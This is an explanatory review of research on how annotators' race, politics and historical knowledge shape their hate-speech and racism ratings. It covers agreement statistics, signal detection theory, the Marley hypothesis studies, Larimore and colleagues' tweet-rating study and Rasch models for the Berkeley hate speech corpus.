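# How annotators' race, politics and experience shape hate-speech ratings

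## How people label hateful text, and how their disagreement is measured

Hate speech detection is the use of computers to find text that attacks people for belonging to a group, such as a race, religion or gender. Social media companies and news sites do this with software called classifiers, which researchers also use to measure online abuse. A classifier learns from examples, so people first have to read thousands of posts and record which ones are hateful, offensive or racist. Researchers call these people, who are usually paid, annotators or raters.

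One annotator will often mark a post about race as racist when another sees nothing wrong with it. Dataset builders mostly treated such disagreements as noise and took an average or a majority vote. Psychologists and computer scientists have since studied whether disagreement about racism is random error or depends on who the annotators are. Most of the evidence comes from the United States and concerns racism against Black people, so it may not apply to other countries or other targeted groups.

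Human ratings still matter now that machines do much of the labelling. For about a decade the standard tool was Perspective API, a free service from Google's Jigsaw unit that scores comments for toxicity. It will run only until December 31, 2026, according to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*. Large language models already label text at scale and will take over many of Perspective's measurements. But Yue (2026), in *"You" Is Not Toxic*, still tested such models against the majority vote of human raters.

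### From a tweet to a training example

A single tweet can illustrate the path from post to classifier. For *Agreeing to Disagree* (2021), Leonardelli, Menini and colleagues collected English tweets about Covid-19, the US presidential election and Black Lives Matter, all widely discussed on Twitter in 2020. One tweet read roughly "@user is outing #BLACK_LIVES_MATTER as a cult! HE IS CORRECT!" The team reworded it slightly so that nobody could trace its author.

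First, between May 24 and June 16, 2020, the team collected tweets that contained terms such as "george floyd" or "#blm". Keyword searches save money because most of what people post is harmless, but they also determine what annotators will see. Thomas Davidson's team, which built a widely used dataset in 2017, started from 1,000 terms in HateBase, an online database of hate-speech vocabulary (Sap, Card and colleagues, 2019, *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*). Such a search can easily miss contempt that uses none of the listed words.

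Leonardelli and colleagues then ran every tweet through five classifiers trained on an older dataset. They sent human annotators equal numbers of tweets on which the classifiers were unanimous, split four to one, and split three to two. Hard cases are therefore far more common in their dataset than on Twitter. Agreement figures from any labelled dataset depend on how the texts were selected as well as on who rated them.

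The annotators came from Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, and all were native speakers from the US. They were asked whether they would find the messages offensive and told to judge independently of their own opinion. A short definition followed, covering profanity and rude, violent or vulgar language meant to insult a person or group, including sarcasm.

Five people rated each tweet. To catch anyone clicking at random, the team hid a test tweet in every batch of five, using tweets that three linguists had labelled unanimously. They threw out a batch if the annotator mislabelled the test tweet, and they removed annotators who scored below 70% on these checks. This filter can also remove sincere annotators who see offence differently from the linguists, though the team limited that risk by using only test tweets on which all three agreed.

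Researchers often collect five ratings per comment as a compromise between reliability and cost. Before the main survey in *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives*, Kumar, Kelley and colleagues (2021) had ten people rate each of 200 comments and checked how soon the running average came within 10% of the ten-person average. It did so after two ratings for 37% of comments and after five for 78%. The raters were Mechanical Turk workers, who are mostly white and lean liberal, so the test could not show whether five ratings capture what the general public thinks.

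Three people rated the tweet about the "cult" as "not offensive" and two rated it as "offensive", so its majority label is "not offensive". A label is the single verdict that a dataset holds for a text. Engineers train a classifier on pairs of texts and labels, using a program that adjusts the classifier's internal numbers until its outputs match the labels as often as possible. The usual set-up discards the two dissenting votes, so the tweet is treated the same as one that all five people rated "not offensive", even though one changed vote would have reversed its label.

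### Six questions that sound like one

Those five people answered a question about offence. They might have voted differently if the team had asked whether the tweet was racist, so comparisons between studies are misleading when readers treat the two questions as the same.

Sap, Card and colleagues asked annotators whether a tweet seemed offensive or disrespectful to them, and then whether anyone could consider it so. The first question asks for the annotator's own reaction and the second for a guess about other people, so an annotator who isn't offended by a joke can still answer yes to the second. In *Annotators with Attitudes*, a later study, Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021) asked both questions again and averaged the answers into one offensiveness score, so the study's findings about "offensiveness" combine annotators' own reactions with their guesses about others.

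The 2021 study asked about racism in a separate question: "In your opinion, how *racist* is this post?" This distinction matters because swearing and racism don't always occur together. One of the study's posts, "I don't like black doctors, it's just my preference", contains no swearing or slurs, but a reader may still find it plainly racist. Another, "I got mosquito bites on my foot and they fucking hurt", may offend someone who dislikes swearing, though it has nothing to do with race.

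"Hateful" usually means hostile to a group. An insult aimed at one politician can be offensive without being hateful, and the remark about doctors is racist, but some readers would not call its tone hateful. "Toxic" is a broader label. Jigsaw defined a toxic comment as "rude, disrespectful, or unreasonable" and likely to drive people out of a discussion. Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) point out in *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* that the annotation scheme let raters apply the label for either reason alone, so rudeness was enough. Hate speech targets people for characteristics such as race, so a toxicity score is a poor measure of it.

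Racial sentiment is a separate measure, for which annotators rate how negative or positive a post is towards a racial group. A post that praises Asian students as born mathematicians would score as positive, but many people would still call it a racist stereotype.

Dialect complicates all six questions. African American English (AAE) is a family of English dialects common among Black Americans, though many of them use it only in some settings or not at all, and some other people speak it too. It has its own grammar and vocabulary, and some of its ordinary phrases look rude to outsiders. For example, "I saw his ass yesterday" means "I saw him yesterday".

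*Subjective Isms?* (Cercas Curry, Abercrombie and Talat, 2024) argues that offence and racism differ in kind. Only the annotator knows whether she took offence, so nobody can correct her. But she can be wrong about racism, the paper argues, because it depends on whether a text draws on a stereotype, and stereotypes belong to a culture, where people can observe and catalogue them. The paper recommends asking about offence and racism separately, and wording the racism question as whether the post refers to a stereotype about a group. However, people within one culture also dispute what counts as a stereotype, and the paper concedes that the borders are fuzzy and that a complete classification may be impossible. It contains no new experiment, but its distinction is useful because disagreement about racism needs an explanation, even if people are expected to differ over what offends them.

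Ordinary readers also interpret these words differently. In another pilot, Kumar and colleagues asked 300 Mechanical Turk workers what they look for when deciding whether a post is "offensive", "hateful" or "toxic". Each person answered about only one of the three words. After attention checks, 225 answers remained, and two coders assigned each to one or more themes.

| Theme in the answer | "Hateful" (74 people) | "Toxic" (79) | "Offensive" (72) |
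|---|---|---|---|
| Insults and put-downs | 55% | 58–62% | 42–44% |
| Racism, hate speech and other attacks on identity | 39–41% | 33–34% | 33–35% |
| Swearing and obscenity | 12% | 19% | 21% |
| Threats and intimidation | 11% | 16% | 11% |
| Off-topic or unconstructive comments | 0% | 9–11% | 3% |

Kumar and colleagues concluded that people read "toxic" most broadly and "hateful" more narrowly, and they chose "toxic" for their main survey of 17,280 people. The numbers support this conclusion, but less firmly than the wording suggests, because with about 75 people per word, a gap of seven points can easily be chance. The clearest difference between the two words is in the last row, where nobody asked about "hateful" mentioned unconstructive or off-topic comments. People mentioned racism at least as often for "hateful" as for "toxic", so a study that asks about toxicity captures more rudeness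 without drawing more attention to race.

### Asking for an opinion or for a rule

A team can ask annotators for their own view or ask them to apply a rule. *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2021) named these approaches descriptive and prescriptive annotation. (NLP, natural language processing, is the branch of computing that deals with human language.) Descriptive annotation works like a survey, and the paper's example of a prompt is "Do you personally feel this post is hateful?" In prescriptive annotation, the team writes one belief into guidelines, and annotators are supposed to set aside their own feelings when they answer a question such as "Does this post meet the criteria for hate speech?" Researchers who study public opinion need descriptive annotation, while platforms that enforce a content policy need prescriptive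 annotation. Such policies can be long, and the guidelines for Facebook moderators that a whistleblower shared in 2021 ran to 300 pages.

An annotator's identity means something different under descriptive and prescriptive annotation. Suppose a Black annotator calls a post hateful and a white annotator does not. Under descriptive annotation both can be right, since each has reported a view. The researcher records the difference and considers whose views the sample includes. Under prescriptive annotation someone has misapplied the rule, or the rule has a gap. If the answers then divide by race across many posts, there is a problem that better guidelines, training or recruitment ought to fix. One group's assumptions may be affecting its reading, or one group may recognise coded insults that the other misses. Cercas Curry and colleagues favour the second explanation, arguing that annotators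 who have never lived with a form of prejudice may fail to recognise it, however careful the guidelines.

In practice, the distinction between descriptive and prescriptive annotation is not always clear. A careless click and a sincere minority opinion look the same in a descriptive dataset, and no set of guidelines covers every post, so prescriptive annotators fill the gaps with their own judgement. Röttger and colleagues could not clearly classify Davidson's 2017 dataset as either, because its brief definition of hate speech left annotators to judge things like intent. The instructions for the "cult" tweet have the same problem, because Leonardelli and colleagues asked people whether *they* would find a message offensive and then told them to set their opinion aside. When two out of five annotators dissent under such instructions, it is unclear whether they hold a different view or interpreted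 the instructions differently.

### Measuring agreement and difference

Four statistics recur in this literature. One describes how much annotators agree, and the other three describe how ratings differ between groups or vary with annotators' attitudes.

**Krippendorff's alpha** measures agreement beyond chance. The formula is α = 1 − D<sub>o</sub>/D<sub>e</sub>, where D<sub>o</sub> is the observed disagreement and D<sub>e</sub> is the disagreement expected if all the ratings were shuffled at random. A value of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no better than chance. Suppose two annotators rate ten posts. They both call four hateful, both call four harmless and split on two. Half of the 20 ratings are "hateful", so shuffling would produce disagreement about 53% of the time, and alpha is 1 − 0.20/0.53, or 0.62. Now suppose they agree that eight posts are harmless and split on the other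 two. They still agree on 80% of posts, but they never agree that a post is hateful. Expected disagreement falls to 19%, and alpha falls to about −0.06. Because hateful posts are usually rare, percentage agreement can be high even when annotators don't agree on which posts are hateful. Alpha also works with many annotators, missing ratings and ordered scales. Some studies instead report Cohen's kappa or Fleiss' kappa, which also correct for chance agreement.

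**Pearson's r** measures how closely two sets of numbers follow a straight line, on a scale from −1 through 0 to 1. Suppose three annotators score 1, 2 and 3 on a conservatism scale and rate a post's offensiveness 5, 4 and 3. Each one-point increase in conservatism comes with a one-point drop in the rating, so r is −1. If the ratings are 5, 3 and 4 instead, the downward trend is weaker and r is −0.5. Squaring r gives the share of the variation in the ratings that the straight line accounts for, which is a quarter in the second example.

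**Cohen's d** is the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation, which is roughly how far a typical person's rating is from their group's average. If one group rates a post 4.0 on average and another 3.6, and the standard deviation is 1, then d is 0.4. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large. Even at 0.4, the groups overlap heavily. If the ratings follow a bell curve, a random member of the first group would rate the post higher than a random member of the second only about 61% of the time.

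**The odds ratio** suits yes-or-no ratings. Odds are the number of yes answers divided by the number of no answers. If 50 of 100 people in one group flag a comment, their odds are 1. If 40 of 100 in another group flag it, their odds are 40/60, or 0.67. The odds ratio is 1/0.67, or 1.5. The first group is only 25% more likely to flag the comment, since 50 is a quarter more than 40, but readers often take an odds ratio of 1.5 to mean "50% more likely". The odds ratio is close to the ratio of the two groups' flagging rates only when few people in either group flag the comment.

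None of these figures alone shows whether disagreement follows identity. Alpha, for instance, pools all annotators. Six annotators, three Black and three white, might split three to three over whether a post is racist. If the votes fell at random, all three "racist" votes would come from the Black annotators one time in twenty, so one such split is weak evidence of a racial difference. If the votes divided the same way on fifty posts, chance would be hard to credit, but race might still have nothing to do with it. Annotators differ in severity, a general tendency to rate any text as more or less hateful than other people do, and three severe annotators who happen to be Black would produce the same result. Separating the effect of race from individual severity takes many annotators from each group as well as many posts.

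## What psychologists found about who perceives racism

Surveys showed that Black and white Americans disagreed about racism long before studies of annotators did. In a 2012 poll, 53% of Black respondents called discrimination against minorities a critical issue, compared with 17% of white respondents. *Group-based Differences in Perceptions of Racism* (Carter and Murphy, 2015) reviews the experiments psychologists ran to explain such gaps, and researchers who study annotators have since drawn on it. It opens with the example of a white person who boards a bus and stands rather than take the only free seat, next to a Black passenger. That may be racism, or the person may just be getting off soon. Many of the posts that annotators rate are ambiguous in the same way.

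### Blatant and subtle racism

Carter and Murphy conclude that white Americans focus mainly on blatant racism, while Black Americans also notice subtle racism. Blatant racism includes slurs and open claims that Black people are inferior. Subtle racism, such as standing further away from a Black colleague or seeming awkward in conversation, is harder to identify because it often comes from people who sincerely say they believe in equality.

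In studies from 2006, Samuel Sommers and Michael Norton gave people a list of traits and behaviours and asked which ones described a "white racist". White and minority participants agreed about overt acts, such as discouraging children from playing with Black people, but minority participants were much more likely to include ambiguous signs, such as feeling anxious around Black people. Because the list spelled out each behaviour, participants didn't have to detect anything, so the groups differed in what they counted as racism.

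White and Black Americans also seem to judge the present against different standards. Richard Eibach and Joyce Ehrlinger asked people how much progress the United States had made towards racial equality since the 1960s. Beforehand, some participants wrote an essay about conditions before the civil rights movement, some wrote about a society that had fulfilled Martin Luther King's dream, and a control group wrote nothing. White participants in the control group answered much like white participants who had written about the past. Minority participants in the control group answered more like those who had written about the ideal. Carter and Murphy infer that white Americans usually compare the present with a worse past, and Black Americans with an equality the country has not reached. This is plausible, but the experiment asked about national progress and did not test whether annotators make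 the same comparisons when they rate tweets.

Both sets of studies compared white people with racial minorities in general, so some of the review's conclusions about Black Americans are also based on answers from other minority groups.

A similar pattern appears in South Africa. In one study in *We cannot empathize with what we do not recognize*, about 195 white South Africans rated the impact of different kinds of racism. On average, they rated structural racism against Black people (racism built into laws and institutions) at 79 for the apartheid era and 38 for today. Their ratings for racism between individuals fell less, from 75 to 47. They rated both kinds of present-day racism against white people at about 75, close to their ratings for racism against Black people under apartheid.

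### Sensitivity and threshold

Carter and Murphy describe the racial difference largely as one of thresholds, with Black Americans needing less evidence than white Americans before they call something racist. But people can also report more racism because they are better at recognising it. Signal detection theory distinguishes a lower threshold from better recognition.

In this theory, every post leaves a reader with an impression of some strength. Racist posts leave stronger impressions on average than harmless ones, but the two ranges overlap, so the reader has to choose a cut-off and call everything above it racist. Her sensitivity is how far apart the two ranges are, and her threshold is where she sets the cut-off.

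Two rates are enough to estimate an annotator's sensitivity and threshold. The hit rate, H, is the share of racist posts that she calls racist. The false-alarm rate, F, is the share of harmless posts that she calls racist. Sensitivity, written d′, equals z(H) − z(F), where z converts a share into standard deviations from the mean of a bell curve. A share of 50% gives a z of 0, and 90% gives 1.28. The threshold, written c, equals −½[z(H) + z(F)]. It is negative for someone who readily calls posts racist and positive for someone who hesitates to.

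Suppose three annotators each read 50 racist posts and 50 harmless ones.

| Annotator | Racist posts called racist | Harmless posts called racist | Total called racist | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 45 (90%) | 20 (40%) | 65 | 1.53 | −0.51 |
| Ben | 30 (60%) | 5 (10%) | 35 | 1.53 | 0.51 |
| Cleo | 45 (90%) | 5 (10%) | 50 | 2.56 | 0 |

Ana and Ben are equally good at telling the posts apart, and each gets 75 of the 100 right. Ana catches more racism than Ben only because she says "racist" more readily. Cleo catches as much as Ana with no more false alarms than Ben, so she is better at the task than either. If a supervisor told Ben to be less cautious, he would rate more like Ana, but he would be no better at telling the posts apart.

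A researcher cannot work any of this out from the totals of 65, 35 and 50 alone. Calculating a false-alarm rate requires an answer key, and studies of racism seldom have one because the participants disagree about what counts as racism. People who define racism differently would also write different keys.

Victor Quintanilla found in 2011 that white judges were more likely than Black judges to dismiss Black workers' claims of race discrimination, particularly when the facts were ambiguous. Carter and Murphy suggest that the white judges may have recognised only blatant discrimination. That could be right, but without knowing which plaintiffs had suffered discrimination, nobody can tell whether the white judges dismissed valid claims or the Black judges allowed weak ones to proceed.

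### Party photographs and memes

According to the abstract reprinted by The Society Pages, in a 2010 study of social media, Brendesha Tynes and Suzanne Markoe showed 217 African American and European American college students images from "racial theme parties", where guests dress as racial stereotypes. The European American students were less likely to react negatively than the African American students. They also scored higher on colour-blind racial attitudes, roughly the belief that race no longer makes much difference to people's lives. Students with low scores were more likely to be bothered by the images.

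These reactions show how offended people were, not whether they judged something racist, so strictly speaking they measure neither sensitivity nor threshold. The link with colour-blind attitudes is also less surprising given that questionnaires on such attitudes usually ask whether racism is still a problem. Someone who thinks it mostly isn't will probably be less troubled by a party photograph.

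In *Racial microaggressions and perceptions of Internet memes*, Williams, Oliver and colleagues (2016) asked students how offensive they found racially themed memes. White students were as likely as students of colour to find the memes offensive, but students of colour rated them as more offensive, according to the summary in Larimore, Kennedy and colleagues (2021), *Reconsidering Annotator Disagreement about Racist Language*. A dataset that recorded only "offensive" or "not offensive" would miss this difference, which appears only on a scale. The ratings don't show whether students of colour perceived more offence in the memes or were simply readier to use the higher numbers.

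Researchers chose the material in both studies, as in earlier experiments on racist speech by Cowan and Hodge in 1996 and Leets in 2001. Gaps measured on hand-picked examples may not hold for ordinary posts.

### Knowledge of past racism

One explanation for the racial gap is that Black and white Americans differ in what they know about past racism. Someone who has learned how often officials and employers discriminated in the past has more reason to suspect discrimination now. Psychologists call this the Marley hypothesis, after a Bob Marley lyric about knowing your history.

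*The Role of Knowledge of Racist History and Identity in Perception* (Nelson, 2010) describes an early test in which White participants read about the Tuskegee study, in which government doctors left Black men's syphilis untreated, and about the FBI's illegal intimidation of Black leaders. Others read about Watergate and the Iran-Contra affair, or read nothing. The first group found a new alleged conspiracy against Black Americans more plausible than the others did. Because participants were assigned at random, this is good evidence that historical knowledge can change a judgement. It doesn't show that the judgement improved, because readers who had only become more suspicious would have answered the same way.

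Nelson saw a related problem in her earlier measure of knowledge. Black participants might have said yes to any story of racism, true or not. So for her dissertation she wrote a 30-item quiz that mixed real events with invented ones. One true item concerned the assassination of the civil rights activist Medgar Evers, and one false item described a man shot outside his Alabama home for trying to integrate professional football. She gave the quiz to 230 white and 79 Black students and counted an answer of "true" only if the student was at least fairly confident.

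On the items about racism, Black students correctly accepted 75% of the real events and white students 50%. Black students wrongly accepted 30% of the invented events and white students 31%. These average rates give a d′, a measure of how well students told real events from invented ones, of about 1.2 for Black students and 0.5 for white students. (Nelson averaged each student's own d′ and got 1.44 and 0.62.) Black students knew more and were no readier to believe invented stories of racism, which counts against the idea that Black Americans see racism everywhere, at least when judging the past.

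Nelson also asked the students to rate how far 14 cases were due to racism, from 1 ("not at all") to 7 ("certainly"). Some were isolated incidents, such as a server who attends to all the white customers first. Others were systemic, such as universities' decisions to end affirmative action. Black students averaged 5.86 on the isolated incidents and white students 4.87. The gap was wider on the systemic cases, where Black students averaged 5.31 and white students 3.76. These cases have no agreed answers, so signal detection cannot measure how accurate the ratings were. Carter and Murphy cite the published version of this research as showing that Black participants perceived racism more accurately, but Nelson's quiz tested accuracy only about history.

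Nelson then checked how much of the gap remained after accounting for quiz scores. The standardised link between race and perceived racism fell from 0.53 to 0.43 for systemic racism and from 0.36 to 0.27 for isolated incidents. Historical knowledge statistically accounted for about a fifth of the first gap and a quarter of the second, leaving most of each gap unexplained. These results don't prove that knowing more history makes people perceive more racism, since people who already suspect racism may read more about its history.

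Nelson, Adams and Salter (2013), in *The Marley Hypothesis*, reported the same pattern among 199 white students at a midwestern university and 74 Black students at two historically Black universities. Drawing the two groups from different universities is a serious weakness, because some historically Black universities require courses in African American studies, and a difference in curricula can look like a difference between races. Nelson's dissertation gives some reason to worry about this, since the knowledge gap there was, if anything, larger on items about Black achievements, such as inventions, than on items about racism.

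Replications have had mixed results. *Ignoring History, Denying Racism* (Bonam, Nair Das and colleagues, 2019) compared Black and white students at one racially diverse university. White students again knew less about past racism, and this statistically explained their greater denial of systemic racism. *Ignorance of History and Perceptions of Racism* (Strickhouser, Zell and Harris, 2018) reported two replications at a different kind of institution in another region. They found no significant difference in knowledge between Black and white students, so knowledge could not explain the gap in perception. That gap was also smaller, at a quarter to a half of its earlier size.

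The knowledge gap between Black and white students thus seems to depend on where researchers recruit. The link between knowledge and perception looks more reliable, partly because it also appears among white people alone. *Ignorance of History and Political Differences in Perception of Racism* (2022) reports two preregistered studies of 463 white Americans. Republicans knew less than Democrats about historical racism and perceived less racism today. Knowledge statistically explained part of the partisan gap in perceiving racism in individual cases.

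Definitions can change people's answers too. In a 2008 experiment by Glenn Adams and colleagues, white students took an online tutorial that presented racism either as a trait of prejudiced people or as a feature of society. Students taught the second view were more likely to see racism in a new structural example, such as an estate agent showing a Mexican American client homes only in poor areas. This difference was still there a week later. The two groups agreed about individual acts, such as shouting a slur. The wording of annotation guidelines could also narrow or widen the gap between raters.

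### Vigilance and the group's image

The vigilance explanation is that experience gives people whose group is often the target of racism reason to watch for early signs of it. If a Black employee overlooks a manager's hostility, she may lose a promotion, while a mistaken suspicion may cause her only some worry. Under signal detection theory, someone in that position is better off setting a low threshold, even though it means more false alarms.

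Experience might also raise sensitivity, as when birdwatchers learn to hear differences between calls. Carter and Murphy conflate sensitivity with threshold when they suggest that white people have higher thresholds because they get less practice at recognising racism. Practice should mostly affect how well people tell cases apart, while the stakes should affect how readily they say "racist". An annotation team would want to know which effect it is dealing with, because instructions can change annotators' thresholds but can't give them experience.

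White Americans may have an opposite motive. Admitting that racism is widespread reflects badly on their group and can make their own success look less deserved. Miguel Unzueta and Brian Lowery tested this in 2008 by asking some white participants to describe the best parts of themselves before answering questions about racism. These participants were more willing than others to accept that racism is structural. In a second study, so were participants who received flattering feedback on an intelligence task, compared with those who received threatening feedback. Neither task taught participants any history, so ignorance cannot explain the result. Participants' views on individual racism didn't change, perhaps because it is easy to distance oneself from an individual racist.

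The Marley study also found that Black students who considered their race more relevant to their identity perceived more racism, while white students who did so perceived less, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Claims of "Post-Racial" Society and Other Denials of Racism May Reflect Ignorance*. This pattern, which knowledge alone would not predict, was stronger for systemic racism than for isolated incidents.

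The clearest evidence that people shift their threshold for racism comes from research on collective narcissism, an inflated belief in the greatness of one's group that needs constant recognition from others. In two studies from 2022, Keon West and colleagues gave white American men a list of discriminatory acts. Men high in collective narcissism defined racism more narrowly when the people committing the acts were white than when they were Black. Because the acts were the same, the difference came from the men requiring more to call an act racist when white people committed it, rather than from failing to notice the act.

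In *The moderating role of collective narcissism in White Americans' psychological defensiveness*, Vu and Rivera (2026) tested whether such people also resist history lessons. In three experiments, 109, 263 and 601 white Americans answered five multiple-choice questions and then read the correct answers. Some got questions about slave patrols, lynching and segregation, while others got neutral topics such as the purchase of Alaska. Everyone then rated whether members of their own ethnic group had been responsible for the events.

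Among people low in collective narcissism, those who read about racism acknowledged more responsibility than those who read about neutral events (6.57 against 5.89 on a seven-point scale in the second experiment). The topic made no significant difference among people high in collective narcissism. This pattern appeared in all three experiments, although the effect in the second was small. Other results were less consistent. In the first experiment, participants high in collective narcissism were more inclined to doubt that the racist events had happened, but this did not replicate in the second.

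Vu and Rivera measured responsibility for the past, not the ability to recognise racism in a new remark, so their results are only indirectly relevant to annotation. But they complicate the Marley hypothesis, because the same facts affected some white people differently from others. Vu and Rivera describe a similar earlier result from Bonam and colleagues, whose lesson on discriminatory housing policy increased white participants' recognition of systemic racism overall but increased denial of present-day racism among those who identified strongly as white.

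These three explanations can all be true at once, and in none of them is race itself the cause. Knowledge, vigilance and attachment to one's group all vary among people of the same race. Carter and Murphy note that members of minorities who think the existing social order is fair perceive less prejudice against their own group, and that white people who reject group hierarchies take minority complaints more seriously. In PsyPost's *Is psychology getting race wrong*, Joel Martinez, a former postdoctoral researcher at Harvard, argues that comparing the averages of racial categories assumes that people within each category broadly agree. He set out to measure how much their perceptions of racism vary.

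## White and non-white annotators rating the same posts about race

Psychologists usually chose the remarks and images that their participants judged, but Larimore and colleagues collected 5,188 tweets about Black Americans and asked 291 people to rate them. They wanted to know whether white and non-white annotators would rate ordinary posts differently, and whether the size of any difference would depend on the post's topic.

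### A small average gap

The tweets came from two research projects. One had collected 1,348 tweets in 2018 and 2019, and the other had taken 3,840 from an archive of tweets with location data, sent from 19 US metropolitan areas between 2012 and 2016. Every tweet contained at least one keyword, such as a common hate-speech term or the phrase "black girl magic". The keywords also matched tweets unrelated to race, including one about drinking a "Black IPA", a beer.

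The annotators were Mechanical Turk workers and students from two classes at one university. After brief training, they rated the racial sentiment of tweets on a seven-point scale from −3 ("very negative") through 0 ("neutral") to +3 ("very positive"). At least five annotators rated each tweet. About 152 annotators identified only as white and not as Hispanic. There were too few annotators to analyse every other group separately, so the team combined about 134 Black, Asian, Latino, multiracial and other annotators into a single "non-white" category.

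Larimore and colleagues then fitted three linear models. A linear model predicts a rating by adding up characteristics of the tweet and the annotator, each multiplied by a weight estimated from the data. In the first model, which included only the annotator's race, white annotators rated tweets 0.071 points more positively than non-white annotators. This difference is tiny on this scale, equivalent to one in fourteen white ratings being a point higher and the rest being the same.

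The second model added the annotator's age and gender, the tweet's length, eight groups of keywords and twelve topics, and the racial gap shrank to 0.042 points. Every keyword group and topic had a statistically significant link with the ratings, far stronger than the link with the annotator's race.

Agreement was low, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.39 for all annotators, 0.44 among white annotators and 0.34 among non-white annotators. Agreement may be lower among non-white annotators because that category includes people of different backgrounds. The team gave no margins of error, so the difference could also be due to chance.

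The overall alpha falls halfway between the figures for white and non-white annotators, which suggests that a white and a non-white annotator disagreed about as much as two people from the same group typically did. If the members of each group had mostly agreed with one another but disagreed with the other group, pooling them would have pushed alpha below both groups' own figures.

### Gaps that depend on the topic

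Larger gaps in opposite directions can average out to a small one. To look for these, Larimore and colleagues used a topic model, a program that finds topics, or sets of words that tend to appear in the same tweets. It treats each tweet as a mixture of topics, so a tweet might be 60% one topic, 30% another and 10% the rest. The researchers read the most typical words and tweets for each topic, then named it.

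The third model let the racial gap change with the amount of a topic in a tweet. For one topic, and leaving out the other characteristics, the equation is

rating = a + b × W + c × T + d × (W × T)

where W is 1 for a white annotator and 0 for anyone else, and T is the topic's share of the tweet. The gap between white and non-white annotators is then b + d × T. Suppose b is 0 and d is 2. White annotators would rate a tweet 0.2 points higher if the topic made up a tenth of it, and 1.2 points higher if it made up six tenths. With a negative d, they would rate such tweets lower instead. Statisticians call d an interaction term.

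Interaction terms were significant for seven of the twelve topics. The team illustrated three of these topics with a tweet each.

| Topic | Tweet | White average | Non-white average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Police brutality | A meeting follows an incident in which police briefly detained an African American man cleaning outside his home in Boulder | 2.0 | 0.4 |
| Empowering history | A Martin Luther King quotation on forgiveness, offered as a thought for Lent | 2 | 0 |
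| Antiracist politics | A white person trying to fight white supremacy admits to being flawed and asks not to take "friendly fire" | 0 | 2 |

White annotators were more positive about the first two tweets and less positive about the third. If such gaps partly cancel out across thousands of tweets, the average gap will be small even though the two groups read some tweets quite differently.

Larimore and colleagues suggest that white annotators may be less attuned to nuance on these topics. They found it striking that white annotators rated the Boulder tweet so positively when it describes a wrongful detention. But the question was about racial sentiment, and it is unclear how to rate that in a news report. Three people who agree that the police behaved badly could still give different ratings if one scored the treatment of the man, another the attempt to make amends, and a third the attitude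 of whoever wrote the tweet.

Neither group gave any of the three tweets a negative average, so in none of these examples did non-white annotators recognise hostility that white annotators missed. Annotators disagreed over whether the King quotation was positive or neutral, perhaps because some saw no racial content in a remark about forgiveness. Annotators were never asked whether a tweet was racist, so the study's results concern a different judgement from the one in the psychologists' experiments.

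### How reliable the topic gaps are

The three tweets are also a poor guide to the usual size of the gap, because the team selected them for disagreement. For each topic, the team took the 10% of tweets in which the topic was most prominent, narrowed these to the 20 on which white and non-white annotators differed most, and picked the one that best matched the model's prediction.

Chance alone could produce gaps this large. A tenth of the dataset is about 519 tweets. If three white and two non-white annotators rated each tweet, race made no difference, and individual ratings had a standard deviation of 1.2 points, about 35 of the 519 tweets would still show a gap of two points or more, because averages of two or three ratings vary widely. That is more than enough to fill a list of the 20 largest gaps. The evidence for the topic gaps therefore has to come from the model rather than the examples.

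The description of that model is confusing. According to the methods section, it contained interaction terms for the three topics in the table, which the team had chosen because they were significant in the first model. But the first model contained no topics, and the results section reports significant interactions for seven. The team may have tested all twelve topics and described only part of the analysis, but readers cannot tell how many tests it ran or how it chose the topics to highlight.

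The topic names also need caution. The most distinctive words for "police brutality" were "man", "teacher", "fool", "nicki", "pride", "doctor" and a shortened form of "history". Those for "antiracist politics" included "like", "look", "start" and "run", and the tweet with the largest share of that topic criticised an unnamed official over the Muslim ban and family separations at the border. The program may have found real patterns in the wording, but a rating gap on topic 9 doesn't necessarily mean that the groups disagree about antiracism.

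Another problem is that each annotator rated many tweets. With at least five ratings for each of 5,188 tweets, the 291 annotators averaged at least 89 ratings each. Someone who tends to give high ratings will do so repeatedly, so we learn much less about white annotators in general from 89 ratings by one of them than from one rating by each of 89. Larimore and colleagues describe ordinary linear models and mention no adjustment for this. Without an adjustment, these models assume that every rating is independent and so overstate the certainty of any difference between groups of annotators.

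If annotators' personal averages had a standard deviation of 0.4 points, the difference between the averages of groups of 152 and 134 people would have a standard error of about 0.047 points. Chance would then often produce a gap as large as 0.071 points, and the reported p-value, below 0.001, would be far too low. The interaction terms could have the same problem, since people may also have consistent personal reactions to particular topics.

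Because the study combines all non-white annotators, it can't show what Black annotators thought of tweets about Black Americans. It groups a Latino student with a Black student, although only the Black student belongs to the group the tweets discuss. This grouping conflicts with the view of Larimore and colleagues that labels for anti-Black racism should ideally reflect Black people's readings.

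### Separating the annotator from the comment

An analysis can deal with repeated ratings by using item response theory, a set of statistical methods from educational testing, to estimate how severe each annotator is. In a school test, a pupil's chance of answering correctly depends on the pupil's ability and the question's difficulty. If examiners mark essays, the result also depends on how strict each examiner is.

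*Measuring a hate speech spectrum with faceted Rasch item response theory* (Kennedy, Bacon and colleagues, 2020) applied this idea to 50,070 comments from YouTube, Twitter and Reddit. These comments are called the Measuring Hate Speech corpus, or the Berkeley corpus after the university where most of the team worked. In August and September 2019, 11,143 Mechanical Turk workers in the United States each rated 26 comments for $7, typically in 49 minutes.

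Annotators answered ten questions about each comment on an identity group. They rated its sentiment, how respectful, insulting or humiliating it was, whether it attacked or defended the group, and whether it presented the group as inferior. They also judged whether it dehumanised the group or called for violence or genocide. Finally, they read a definition of hate speech and said whether the comment met it. Kennedy and colleagues combined the answers into one score that runs from supportive speech, through neutral remarks, to calls for genocide.

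Their model describes the choice between one answer and the next more hateful one, such as "agree" and "strongly agree":

log(p<sub>k</sub> / p<sub>k−1</sub>) = θ − δ − α − τ<sub>k</sub>

Here p<sub>k</sub> is the probability of the more hateful answer and p<sub>k−1</sub> the probability of the one just below it. The comment's hatefulness is θ, the question's difficulty is δ, and the annotator's severity is α. A question about genocide has a higher difficulty than one about insults because fewer comments justify a yes. The last term, τ<sub>k</sub>, allows some steps on an answer scale to be harder than others.

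The model subtracts an annotator's severity (α), so a more severe annotator is *less* likely to call a comment hateful. The word makes more sense in an exam, where a severe examiner gives low marks. In the Berkeley corpus, a low mark means a less hateful comment.

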